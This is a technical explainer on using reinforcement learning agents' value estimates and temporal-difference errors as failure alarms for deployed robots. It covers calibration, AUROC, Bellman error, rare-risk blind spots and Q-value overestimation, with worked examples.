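# Value estimates as a failure signal in deployed reinforcement learning agents

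## How an agent's value estimate could warn of failure

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that its designers set high for good results and low for bad ones. Over many attempts, a training procedure adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Engineers have built game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models this way.

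Many of these agents also learn to predict how much reward they will collect from the present moment onward. This prediction helps with training, but it could also be useful afterwards. If a robot working in an office building predicts very little reward, or collects far less than it predicted, something may be going wrong, and a warning could let the operator act before anything breaks. For the warning to be useful, the prediction must be accurate, and it must also differ between runs that fail and runs that succeed early enough for someone to act.

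### A robot at a door

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016) describes two robot arms that learned from scratch to pull open a door in about two and a half hours. Twenty times a second, the control program reads the state s, which consists of the joint angles and speeds, the gripper's position and the door's orientation. The agent follows a policy, a rule that turns each state into an action a, which here is a set of joint movements. The reward at each step decreases with the distance between the gripper and the handle, increases as the handle and door move toward the open position, and decreases slightly for large movements.

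What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode (one attempt at the door), with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, was 0.98 in the door experiments. At twenty steps a second, this gives a reward one second away about two thirds of its full weight, and a reward five seconds away about 13%. Even a perfect prediction of this return would therefore contain little information about events more than several seconds ahead, which limits how early it could warn of a failure.

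Two expected returns do most of the work in the field. The definitions are standard, and both the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and the robot-training paper *RLinf-VLA* (2025) give them in the same form:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

V(s) is the average return from state s if the agent keeps following its policy π. Q(s,a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. The true averages are unknown in practice, so the agent learns approximations. The learned V(s) is called the value estimate, the learned Q(s,a) is called the Q-value, and the network that produces value estimates is called the critic.

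The critic learns from its own surprises. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* defines the temporal-difference (TD) error as the reward just received, plus the discounted estimate for the new state, minus the estimate for the old one:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic's estimate is 10 as the gripper closes on the handle. The gripper slips, the step yields a reward of 0.5, and the new estimate is 6. The TD error is 0.5 + 0.98 × 6 − 10, or −3.62: the step went worse than predicted. During training the algorithm would now lower its estimate for the earlier state. In deployment, with the critic frozen, the same number can serve as a measure of surprise. It becomes available one step late, because it needs the next state. For a frozen critic the chapter also derives an exact identity: the return minus the original estimate equals the discounted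 sum of all the TD errors that follow. A disappointing episode is therefore a run of small disappointments that an observer could in principle add up as they happen. (Averaging the TD error over everything that could happen next gives the Bellman error, which is a different quantity from the value error, the distance between an estimate and the true expected return.)

### Four kinds of value alarm

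Most failure monitors for robots have the same basic structure. In the methods that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compares, the monitor computes a score at each step, adds it to a running total, and reports a failure once the total passes a threshold that engineers have set from earlier runs. A value alarm is any warning rule whose score comes from value estimates, whether or not it adds up the scores.

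The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when the value estimate is low. *Asking for Help* (Gokmen, Ho and Khansari, 2023) tested this on robots that opened latched meeting-room doors. Values ranged from +1 for a successful ending to −1 for a failed one, discounted by distance from the end, so an estimate near zero was normal at the start. In one failed run, the estimate stayed positive while the door swung open, then fell below −0.3 as the robot's elbow was about to hit the door frame, and the robot stopped and asked for help. The rule that scored best on the recorded runs was to stop after 20 consecutive frames, or two seconds, at or below −0.15. At run time, this alarm needs only the current observation and the value network, but engineers can only choose a threshold sensibly if they have past runs that people have marked as successes or failures.

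A second rule is to raise an alarm when the value estimate drops suddenly, whatever its level. This requires storing a few recent estimates but does not require the reward. The rule can raise false alarms because value counts only future reward. Once the 2016 robot has opened the door and the episode is nearly over, little reward remains, so a critic that tracks the remaining time will show a falling value just as the robot succeeds. The TD error corrects for this by adding back the reward just received, but the monitor then needs access to that reward.

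The prediction gap has the same requirement. It is the return received minus the return predicted, over an episode or part of one. A monitor can estimate the gap before the episode ends by adding the rewards of the last k steps to the discounted current estimate and comparing the total with the estimate from k steps ago. *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a driver who expects a thirty-minute trip, sits in a traffic jam for twenty-five minutes, and now expects to need twenty-five more. The driver can tell before arriving that the first estimate was twenty minutes short.

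The driver has a clock, but a deployed robot often has no equivalent. The door-opening arms got their reward from a motion sensor that the experimenters had fixed to the back of the door, and ordinary doors don't have one. More generally, *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir et al., 2020) argues that a detailed reward function is fairly easy to craft for training but often impractical in deployment, where it may take substantial engineering. The paper therefore assumes no reward once the policy leaves the training environment.

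A learned reward can take the place of a sensor. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016) replaced the door sensor with a network that computes a reward from camera images. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a reward from task progress during the run of a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. That method drops the value function, on the grounds that a single episode is too little data to learn one, so it has no prediction to compare with the reward. A learned reward can also go wrong in an unfamiliar room.

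*To Err is Robotic* (Du, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that detects failure by checking whether its value estimate rises as fast as it should. The reward is −1 for every step before success, without discounting, so the value estimate is minus the expected number of steps left. If the estimate is −40 and twenty steps later it is −35, the robot has spent twenty steps getting five steps closer and is fifteen behind schedule. It then withdraws its arm and tries another approach. Both estimates come from the same network, so an unfamiliar mistake could make the later one wrong. Du and colleagues answer that the earlier estimate usually dates from before the mistake, when the scene still looked familiar, and that in their experiments unfamiliar mistakes made the estimates fluctuate in ways that were easy to detect. Comparing the estimates with the schedule reveals only delay,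 so it would miss damage done by a robot that stays on schedule.

The last kind of alarm uses disagreement among several value estimates. Engineers train a handful of critics on the same task from different random starting points. The critics should agree where training data were plentiful but may disagree where data were thin. Running all of them at every step takes more computing time, but the monitor doesn't need a reward signal. It can't detect a mistake that all the critics have learned.

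### The agent's own critic and models fitted later

The 2016 door robot learned its critic and policy together. A single Q-function supplied both the value of a state and the preferred action there, so each update to it changed the robot's behaviour. Other algorithms use separate networks, but the critic's estimates still guide the policy's training. In both cases the estimate comes from the system that produced the behaviour, and in that sense it is the agent's own estimate of how well it will do.

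Much of the robotics evidence uses value estimates that did not come from training the agent by reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues fitted their value function to human demonstrations, so it predicts how long the human expert would need. Their policy imitates the same demonstrations. Gokmen and colleagues also used an imitation policy, and fitted their values to about 9,000 human-labelled runs from more than 100 earlier policies. Theirs is a mixed case because they trained the value network and the new policy together, with shared layers, but the returns in the data still came from the earlier policies. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) fits a success predictor to labelled runs of finished vision-language-action models. It proves that the best such predictor, by a squared-error measure, is the policy's value function,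 so it is fair to call the predictor's output a value estimate.

A separate model fitted after the agent is trained plays no part in choosing actions, so an engineer could delete it without changing how the robot moves. It may well make a better alarm than the agent's own critic, because its developers can train it on many failures and choose what it predicts. But its success is weak evidence about the critic, which learned only from the states and rewards that came up in the agent's training.

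### Failure and low reward

A failure is an outcome that the operator counts as unacceptable, whether or not the reward function penalises it. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes functional faults, in which the agent reaches an unsafe state, from reward faults, in which its total reward falls below a set level. In the paper's example, a car earns a point for each time step above 60 miles per hour and loses one for each step below. A car that stays at 25 has a reward fault even if it hits nothing. If the reward instead depends on arrival time, a car that skips stop signs can earn more than a careful one because it arrives sooner.

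The door robot's reward has no term for an elbow scraping the frame. If the arm scrapes the frame and the door still opens, the return is high, so a high value estimate was correct even though the door is damaged. Gokmen and colleagues avoided this problem through their choice of labels. People labeled whole runs and counted collisions as failures, so low value and failure meant nearly the same thing. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) likewise leaves the standard of acceptable performance to a human evaluator outside the agent. A value estimate can at best predict the reward it was trained on, so if that reward is faulty, even an accurate estimate can miss a failure.

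### Judging an alarm

A value estimate is accurate if its value error is small. It is calibrated if its predictions match average outcomes, so that about 70% of the runs given a 70% chance of success do succeed. A score discriminates well if it separates runs that fail from runs that succeed, regardless of the score's scale.

Five hypothetical attempts to open the door show how much a critic's calibration and discrimination can differ. The reward is 1 if the door opens and 0 if it doesn't, without discounting, so the value estimate is a predicted chance of success. Two critics each estimate the value five seconds into every attempt.

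| Run | Outcome | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Door opens | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Door opens | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Door opens | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Fails at 12 seconds | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Fails at 5.2 seconds | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Critic A is badly calibrated, since its average prediction is 93% and only 60% of the runs succeed. Yet an alarm set at 0.92 flags both failures and none of the successes. Critic B is perfectly calibrated but useless as an alarm, because no threshold separates the failures from the successes. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues make the same point about any predictor that always outputs the average success rate.

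Choosing the critic with the better Brier score, the usual overall measure, would be a mistake here. The score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better, and Critic A scores 0.32 while Critic B scores 0.24. But engineers with labelled runs can fix Critic A by stretching the scale of its estimates, which doesn't change how the runs are ranked, while no rescaling will help Critic B. For an alarm, discrimination is therefore harder to get than calibration. Calibration becomes important when an operator wants to read the estimate as a probability or use the same threshold on a new task.

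Researchers usually report discrimination as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run looks more alarming than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but an operator must choose one. Raising Critic A's threshold to 0.955 means that run 3 also triggers a warning, which brings the false-alarm rate (the share of successful runs that trigger a warning) to one in three.

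People sometimes confuse the false-alarm rate, the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, with the share of alarms that are false. Gokmen and colleagues write that their robot wrongly asked for help on 14% of successful runs. But their results table gives 86% precision (the share of alarms that were right), 81% recall (the share of failures caught) and 89% accuracy, which together imply a false-alarm rate of about 7%. The 14% matches the share of alarms that were false, so the mistake makes their method look worse than it is. They add that catching 97% of failures would bring "57% false positives", but don't say whether that is a share of successful runs or of alarms.

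Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use successful runs to set their alarm threshold, with a statistical procedure that limits false alarms on new successful runs to a rate chosen in advance. This guarantee holds only if the new runs resemble the old ones, so it is lost under distribution shift, when the situations in deployment differ from those in training. Operators most want the alarm to work in unfamiliar situations like these.

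Lead time is the time between an alarm and the failure it predicts. In the table, an alarm at five seconds leaves seven seconds to save run 4 and a fifth of a second to save run 5. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), which proposes a monitor for vision-language-action models, defines its design goal as a weighted trade-off between separating failures from successes and detecting failures early. Waiting for more evidence usually makes an alarm more reliable but delays it. The loss in reliability from a shorter wait can be small. When Gokmen and colleagues cut the required run of low values from two seconds to half a second, their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.83 to 0.81.

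A score can also have a high AUROC without giving any advance warning. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) shows how this happens on a simulated robot benchmark where an episode stops as soon as the robot succeeds and otherwise runs to a step limit. Successful episodes took a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones 28, and episode length alone separated the two with an AUROC of 1.000. Any score that takes its maximum over the whole episode inherits some of that separation, because a longer episode has more chances to reach a high maximum. But the final length isn't known until the episode ends, so it can't serve as a warning. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring every run of a task only up to the length of the shortest one. The other remedy is to compare only episodes still running at a given moment. Late in the episode, those are the failures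 and the slow successes, which are harder to tell apart but are the runs an operator would still be watching.

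## What a gap between predicted and received reward can prove

It takes one line of algebra to show that the prediction gap over a whole episode equals the discounted sum of the TD errors. Take an episode of T steps that begins in state s₀, and set V(s_T) = 0 because nothing is left to collect after the last step. Writing out the TD errors gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\delta_t=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(\gamma^{t+1}V(s_{t+1})-\gamma^tV(s_t)\right)=G_0-V(s_0)$$

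In the second sum, every estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign, as the estimate for the new state, and once with a minus sign, as the estimate for the old one. The two terms cancel, which leaves the return minus the first estimate.

The derivation holds however bad the estimates are, even if the critic produces random numbers. Once the first estimate and the rewards are fixed, later estimates affect only when the surprises arrive, not their total.

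The same cancellation works for the gap over the first n steps of an episode, which *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes as the discounted sum of the first n TD errors. This gap uses an estimate in place of the rest of the return. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) explains that, in training, this substitution usually reduces noise but introduces bias, because the estimate generally isn't the true expected return. For a monitor, a gap over a few steps is therefore less noisy than the full one but depends more on the critic that the operator is trying to check.

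The cancellation also requires the same frozen critic at every step. Many training programs take the next state's estimate from an older copy of the network, and TD errors logged that way don't add up to the gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) describes two definitions of the TD error that researchers use, the target minus the prediction and the difference between successive predictions, which can differ when a neural network produces the estimates. The identity requires the first definition.

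### When the surprise arrives

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for opening a door at the last of three steps, and nothing before that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct value estimates for the three states are 8.1, 9 and 10. On a normal run, the TD errors are 0.9 × 9 − 8.1, 0.9 × 10 − 9 and 10 − 10, which are all zero.

Suppose the door jams and the reward never arrives. If the critic gives the jammed state the same value as the normal one, the estimates are still 8.1, 9 and 10, and the only nonzero TD error is −10 at the last step, when the attempt is already over. If the critic instead gives the jammed state a value of 4, the second TD error is 0.9 × 4 − 9, or −5.4, and the third is −4. The table adds two more possible estimates for the jammed state.

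| Estimate in the third state | TD error, step 1 | TD error, step 2 | TD error, step 3 | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −8.1 |
| 4 | 0 | −5.4 | −4 | −8.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −9 | 0 | −8.1 |
| 20 | 0 | +9 | −20 | −8.1 |

The robot received three zero rewards in every row, and the discounted sum is the same too. Only the critic's value estimate for the jammed state differs, so the early warning has to come from that estimate. In the second row, just over half of the discounted gap appears one step early. In the last row, the critic wrongly gives the jammed state an unusually high value, so the surprise is positive just before the failure. A monitor that watched for negative surprises would raise no alarm at that step.

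A reward that arrives throughout the episode can help reveal a fault. The 2016 door-opening robot received more reward at each step as the door moved, so a jam would have reduced its reward immediately. But this only works for faults that affect something the reward function measures, and many tasks give a single reward at the end.

### How large a gap chance can produce

If the estimates are exactly right, the average TD error is zero in every state. The true value function satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

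$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_t+\gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s]$$

For a correct critic, subtracting V(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation leaves zero on the left and the average TD error on the right. *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026) gives this proof. The discounted sum of the TD errors therefore also averages zero, so the gap between predicted and received reward is zero on average.

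A gap that persists over many episodes proves that the estimates aren't the true values of this policy in this environment. It doesn't prove the cause, which may be that the critic was wrong from the start or that the environment has changed since training. It also doesn't prove that the agent is failing. If the critic predicts 50 and the agent reliably earns 40, the gap stays at −10 even if 40 is acceptable.

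A single episode proves much less. Suppose that the door opens on 90% of attempts even when everything is in order, and that chance decides the outcome at the last step. The correct estimates are now 7.29, 8.1 and 9. A successful attempt ends with a gap of +0.81 and a failed one with a gap of −7.29, and the average is zero. One gap of −7.29 is what a sound robot with a perfect critic produces every tenth attempt. Five of them in ten attempts would be much stronger evidence, since chance alone would produce five or more only about once in 600 such series. (Sequential tests apply the same reasoning continuously.)

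To use this reasoning, an operator needs to know how much the return varies under normal conditions. When the estimates are exact, the TD errors at different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances simply add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta_t^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s]$$

*Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) proves a more general version of this equation. The general version has the same form as the equation for value, so the same learning algorithm can solve it. As *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) explains, the programmer uses the squared TD error as the reward and squares the discount. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026) similarly proves that the variance of a complete return is the sum of the variances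 of its segments. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) gives a method for learning the mean and the variance together from a single stream of experience. It also gives a number of steps after which, with high probability, the errors in both estimates are below a chosen level in every state.

In the door example, the variance at the last step is 9. Discounting it back over two steps gives 5.9, so the standard deviation of the gap is 2.43. A failed attempt is then three standard deviations below the prediction. If the gap followed a normal distribution, one that low would occur about once in 740 episodes, but here it occurs once in ten. An engineer who set the threshold from the standard deviation alone would badly underestimate how often false alarms occur. Returns that depend on a single success or failure are often this lopsided.

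### Small surprises and large errors

If a persistent gap proves that the critic is wrong, it is tempting to conclude that small surprises prove it is right. They don't, as Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed for the Bellman error, the average TD error at a state and action. They define it with the opposite sign from the TD error above, as the estimate minus the target, so that an overestimate counts as positive. Writing ε for the Bellman error and Δ for the value error, they derive

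$$\varepsilon(s,a)=\Delta(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]$$

Any value estimate is the true value plus an error. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so they drop out of the average gap between predicted and received reward, leaving the current error minus the discounted average error at the next step. If these two terms are similar, they nearly cancel.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic whose estimates are 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 100 − 99, or 1, at every step. A second critic, whose value error alternates between +1 and −1 as the agent moves back and forth between two states, has a Bellman error of size 1 + 0.99, or 1.99. The second critic's estimates are a hundred times more accurate, but its Bellman error is about twice as large. More generally, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that with this discount factor, an average absolute Bellman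 error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

The signs of the surprises matter as well as their sizes. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that the value error is the average Bellman error over the states the policy goes on to visit, weighted by discounting and multiplied by 1/(1−γ), which is 100 here. A Bellman error of +1 at every step therefore adds up to a value error of 100, while errors that alternate in sign mostly cancel. The value error is again the sum of TD errors, averaged over many runs. A monitor that adds up signed surprises can detect a constant bias, whereas one that averages their squares may miss it.

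Even the signed sum may show the bias late. Suppose the critic that is 100 too high evaluates a 50-step episode. The estimate after the last step is zero by definition, so the full bias must appear in the sum by then. The first 49 steps each produce a surprise of −1 on average, which might be hard to see among ordinary fluctuations. Together they contribute about −39 to the discounted sum, and the last step contributes the other −61.

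These cancellations also occur in trained networks. Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics for expert policies on five simulated locomotion tasks, using methods that included minimising the Bellman error directly and fitting the critic to the returns. When they trained on a single 1,000-step run of the simulated HalfCheetah robot, the critic that minimised the Bellman error had an average Bellman error of 0.41 and an average value error of 23.39. The critic fitted to the returns had a Bellman error of 2.76, nearly seven times as large, but a value error of only 2.75. The simulator and policy were deterministic, so random outcomes can't explain the difference.

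Among critics trained to minimise the Bellman error directly, that error correlated strongly with the value error when both were measured on the policy's own runs, with coefficients from 0.74 to 0.99 across the five tasks. On runs of a slightly noisier policy, the correlations were negative on all five. A deployed agent follows its own policy, so the strong correlation may hold when an operator compares similarly trained critics. But it doesn't establish a level of Bellman error below which a critic is safe to trust.

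### States missing from the data

The Bellman equation identifies the true values only if it holds in every state that the policy can reach. With incomplete data, a critic can have no Bellman error on the data and still be wrong by any amount. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero, and the data contain only the step from the first state to the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that values the first state at 100 and the second at about 101 has no Bellman error on that step. The data can't be used to check the second state's value because they contain no step that leaves it.

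*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a less artificial example. A policy keeps an engine running at low mileage and replaces it at high mileage. Of the four combinations of mileage and action, the data omit only replacement at high mileage, which is what the policy would do there. Rawat sets the missing Q-value 10 too high and solves the Bellman equations for the other three. The Bellman error is then zero, up to rounding, on all three observed combinations, but their value errors range from 7.36 to 9.00. The true Q-values are between 4 and 5.4, so the critic predicts about three times the return that the policy will earn.

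Once deployed, the agent will eventually replace an engine at high mileage and encounter the missing step. The surprise will be smaller than the value error of 10 because the inflated estimate for the next state cancels most of that error. A replaced engine returns to low mileage, where the value error is 8.18, and the discount factor in this example is 0.9, so the average surprise is 10 − 0.9 × 8.18 in size, or about 2.6.

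Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem when they trained critics on runs of a policy with added noise. At the highest noise level on the simulated Humanoid robot, minimising the Bellman error directly gave a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07 and an average value error equal to 63% of the average true value. The method that fits the critic to its own earlier estimates had a Bellman error of 484 but a value error of 10%, so choosing between the two by Bellman error would have selected the less accurate critic.

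Failure detection often depends on the critic's estimates in situations for which it had little or no training data. A robot may train on thousands of doors that open and few that jam, so a low training error is mainly evidence about the critic's estimates on normal runs and may be weak evidence about its estimate in front of a jammed door.

More data can't always reveal a critic's value error or Bellman error. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) restates a result from Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook, which gives examples of environments with identical observations and rewards but different value errors and Bellman errors. The agent in these examples sees only part of the true state, as a robot with a camera does, so it can't tell from any number of observations which environment it is in. An engineer can still look for a good critic without knowing its value error, because the textbook also shows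 that the estimate with the smallest average squared prediction gap has the smallest value error, and the squared gap can be computed from recorded returns.

### The best predictor of success

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues apply this idea to robots that either succeed or fail. They score a predictor f at each moment of an episode, using h_t for everything observed up to time t and Y for the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The sequential Brier score is the ordinary Brier score of the predictions made at time t:

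$$\mathrm{BS}(f,t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[(f(h_t)-Y)^2]$$

Their theorem identifies the predictor with the lowest score. The proof considers the total reward R of an episode and splits the expected squared error at a given history into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[(R-f(h_t))^2\mid h_t]=\mathrm{Var}(R\mid h_t)+\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R\mid h_t]-f(h_t)\right)^2$$

The first part is the variation that remains given everything observed so far, and no choice of f can reduce it. The second part is zero if f equals the expected total reward, meaning the rewards already received plus the expected rewards still to come. If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, then R is the same as Y, the agent has received nothing yet, and the expected reward still to come is the chance of success. That chance is also the policy's value function without discounting, so engineers can train a failure predictor with TD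 learning, as the paper does on robot data.

The condition on the reward matters because the theorem is about the total reward itself, while the paper defines success more generally as a total reward above some threshold. Suppose success means collecting at least 5. In one state the robot always collects 6, and in another it collects 0 or 12 with equal probability. Both states have a value of 6, but the chance of success is 100% in the first and 50% in the second. An agent trained on a detailed reward may therefore have a perfect critic that predicts success poorly.

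The Brier score combines two properties that an operator would want to know separately. If F is the prediction and η(F) is the actual success rate among runs with that prediction, then

$$\mathrm{BS}=\mathbb{E}[(F-\eta(F))^2]+\mathbb{E}[\eta(F)(1-\eta(F))]$$

The first term measures calibration. The second, which Francis-Meretzki and colleagues call accuracy, measures how mixed the outcomes are among runs that received the same prediction. It is zero if every group contains only successes or only failures, and largest if the groups are split evenly between the two. This sense of accuracy is different from value error. Lower is better for both terms.

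In the earlier table of five door-opening attempts, Critic B predicted 0.60 for every run, which was the actual success rate, so its whole score comes from the mixture of outcomes. Critic A gave each run a different prediction, so no group contains both successes and failures, and its whole score comes from calibration. Rescaling can change only the calibration term unless it merges groups, so it helps Critic A but not Critic B.

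TD errors have the same limitation. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) examines critics whose TD error averages zero among states with the same estimate. This condition is weaker than an average of zero in every state, and easier to check. But Critic B would meet it. If its estimate stays at 0.60 until the end, its final TD error is +0.4 on three runs and −0.6 on two, which averages zero. Van der Laan and Kallus note that recalibrating a critic can remove systematic errors among states with equal estimates but can't recover information that the estimates have lost. An operator who finds an average TD error of zero may therefore have a very good critic or one that ignores the robot entirely.

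### Chance limits even a perfect critic

However, Critic B's estimates may have been correct. If all five attempts had a 60% chance of success at the five-second mark, then 0.60 was the right estimate each time. No monitor could have reliably predicted at that point which attempts would succeed, so Critic A separated them by luck.

How well a perfect critic can separate failures from successes depends on how much the true risk varies between runs. Suppose half of a robot's attempts have a 10% chance of failing and the other half have a 40% chance, and the critic predicts these chances exactly. The riskier half produces 80% of the failures, but also 40% of the successes. If we pick one failed run and one successful run at random, the failed run has the higher predicted risk 48% of the time, and the two are tied 44% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.70. No other score based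 on the same observations can do better on average, so retraining the critic would not help.

The same ceiling applies to medical risk prediction. In the simulations of *Risk prediction for individual patients*, AUROC was 0.67 when patients' risks followed a bell curve, 0.83 when they were spread evenly, and 0.93 when most were close to the extremes. The 0.83 matches the exact ceiling for perfect predictions of evenly spread risks, 5/6. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* notes that perfect separation would require a predicted risk of 1 for everyone who develops the disease and 0 for everyone else. It measures how well a perfect predictor separates the two groups by dividing the variance of the risks by the largest variance possible at the same overall disease rate. This ratio equals the difference in average risk between the people who develop the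 disease and those who don't. For the robot above, it is 0.0225 / 0.1875, or 0.12. The failed runs had an average risk of 34% and the successful ones 22%, so even perfect estimates for the two groups overlap heavily.

This ceiling usually rises during an episode. If a gripper slips by chance eight seconds into an attempt, a critic can distinguish that run from the others at nine seconds but not at seven. The available lead time therefore depends partly on the task. A low AUROC early in the episode may mean that the critic is bad or that the failures haven't begun.

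### An average hides rare disasters

A value estimate is an average, so a small chance of a large loss hardly changes it. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of falling down the stairs, and collects a return of 100 if it stays upright and nothing if it falls. The value is 0.99 × 100, or 99. Another robot takes a slightly longer route with no stairs and collects exactly 99 every time. A perfect critic gives both the same value, so no threshold on that value can distinguish them, even though over 10,000 runs each, the first robot would fall about 100 times and the second would never fall.

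The designers could penalize falls more heavily. If a fall ended the episode with a return of −900, the value near the stairs would drop to 90, and the critic's estimate would give a stronger signal of the risk. But they would have to anticipate the fall when they wrote the reward function, and a penalty that large may also make the robot too cautious to be useful.

Estimating the variance of the return helps distinguish these two robots, since the standard deviation is about 10 for the first and zero for the second. But variance increases with good luck as well as bad. A third robot that is never in danger, usually collects 98 and has a 1% chance of an extra 100 also has an average of 99 and a standard deviation of about 10.

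Estimating the whole distribution of returns distinguishes all three. An operator could then set the alarm on the chance that the return falls below an unacceptable level, rather than on the average. This would also solve the earlier problem of the two states with a value of 6, because the distribution gives the chance of collecting at least 5 in each. After an episode, the operator could check how often a return as low as the one received should occur, without assuming a bell curve.

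*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* studies a method that learns a distribution by estimating its quantiles, the levels that the return is below with given probabilities. With too few quantiles, the estimates can miss a rare fall. With 20 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at 2.5%, and near the stairs all 20 would equal 100, because only 1% of the returns are lower. With 100, the lowest is at 0.5% and would reflect the fall. The training data must also contain falls. In 100 training runs with a 1% risk each, there is a 37% chance that the robot never falls, and a distribution learned from those runs alone would not include the possibility of a fall.

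## Value estimates measured against actual returns

The most direct way to check a critic is to run the agent and compare the critic's value estimates with the actual returns, averaging the difference over thousands of states or many episodes. The comparisons below use the tasks the agents trained on, which should be the easiest case for a critic. Even on these tasks, the value estimates are too high for many agents that choose actions by Q-value.

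### Why taking a maximum inflates estimates

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that moves each Q-value toward a target:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The maximum runs over the actions available in the next state. Suppose a robot at a door can push or pull, and both actions have a true value of 10. Each Q-value is off by 1 and is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the other, so there are four equally likely cases.

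| Q-value for pushing | Q-value for pulling | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 11 | 9 | 11 |
| 9 | 11 | 11 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |

Each Q-value is right on average, but the maximum of the two averages 10.5, because it is too high if either Q-value is too high and too low only if both are too low.

The bias usually increases with the number of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that if m actions are equally good and the errors in their value estimates are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m−1)/(m+1) on average. That is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for the 18 joystick actions of an Atari console.

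This effect can occur without random noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues also fitted curves to the exact values of ten equally good actions, leaving out different points for each action. At almost every point, the highest of the ten curves was above the true value. More flexible curves fitted the known points better but were less accurate between them, which made the overestimation worse.

The bias then spreads from state to state, because the target for one state contains the estimate for the next. If every state had errors like the robot's, the average bias b would settle where b = γ(b + 0.5), with γ the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, b is 49.5, so errors of size 1 could make an estimate almost 50 too high. This is an extreme case, because it assumes that the task never ends and that training never corrects the errors.

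Double Q-learning, an older method, reduces the bias by training two Q-functions on different experience. One selects the action with the highest estimated value, and the other estimates that action's value. In the door example, the second Q-function's errors are independent of the choice, so its estimate averages 10.

### Atari games

DQN (deep Q-network) combines Q-learning with a neural network to play Atari games from the screen image. Van Hasselt and colleagues averaged its value estimates over evaluation phases of 125,000 steps. They then ran the best policy from training for several episodes and averaged the discounted return from every state it visited. DQN overestimated the returns in all 49 games, by widely varying amounts.

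In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose so far that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as the estimates rose. An alarm triggered by low value estimates would have become less likely to go off as the agent got worse. This happened during training, while the critic and the policy were both changing, so a frozen critic may behave differently. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite a slight overestimate. Overestimating every state by the same amount doesn't change the ranking of actions or the ranking of states that an alarm would use.

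Double DQN picks the action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy of that network. This brought the value estimates much closer to the actual returns. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median score over the 49 Atari games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%.

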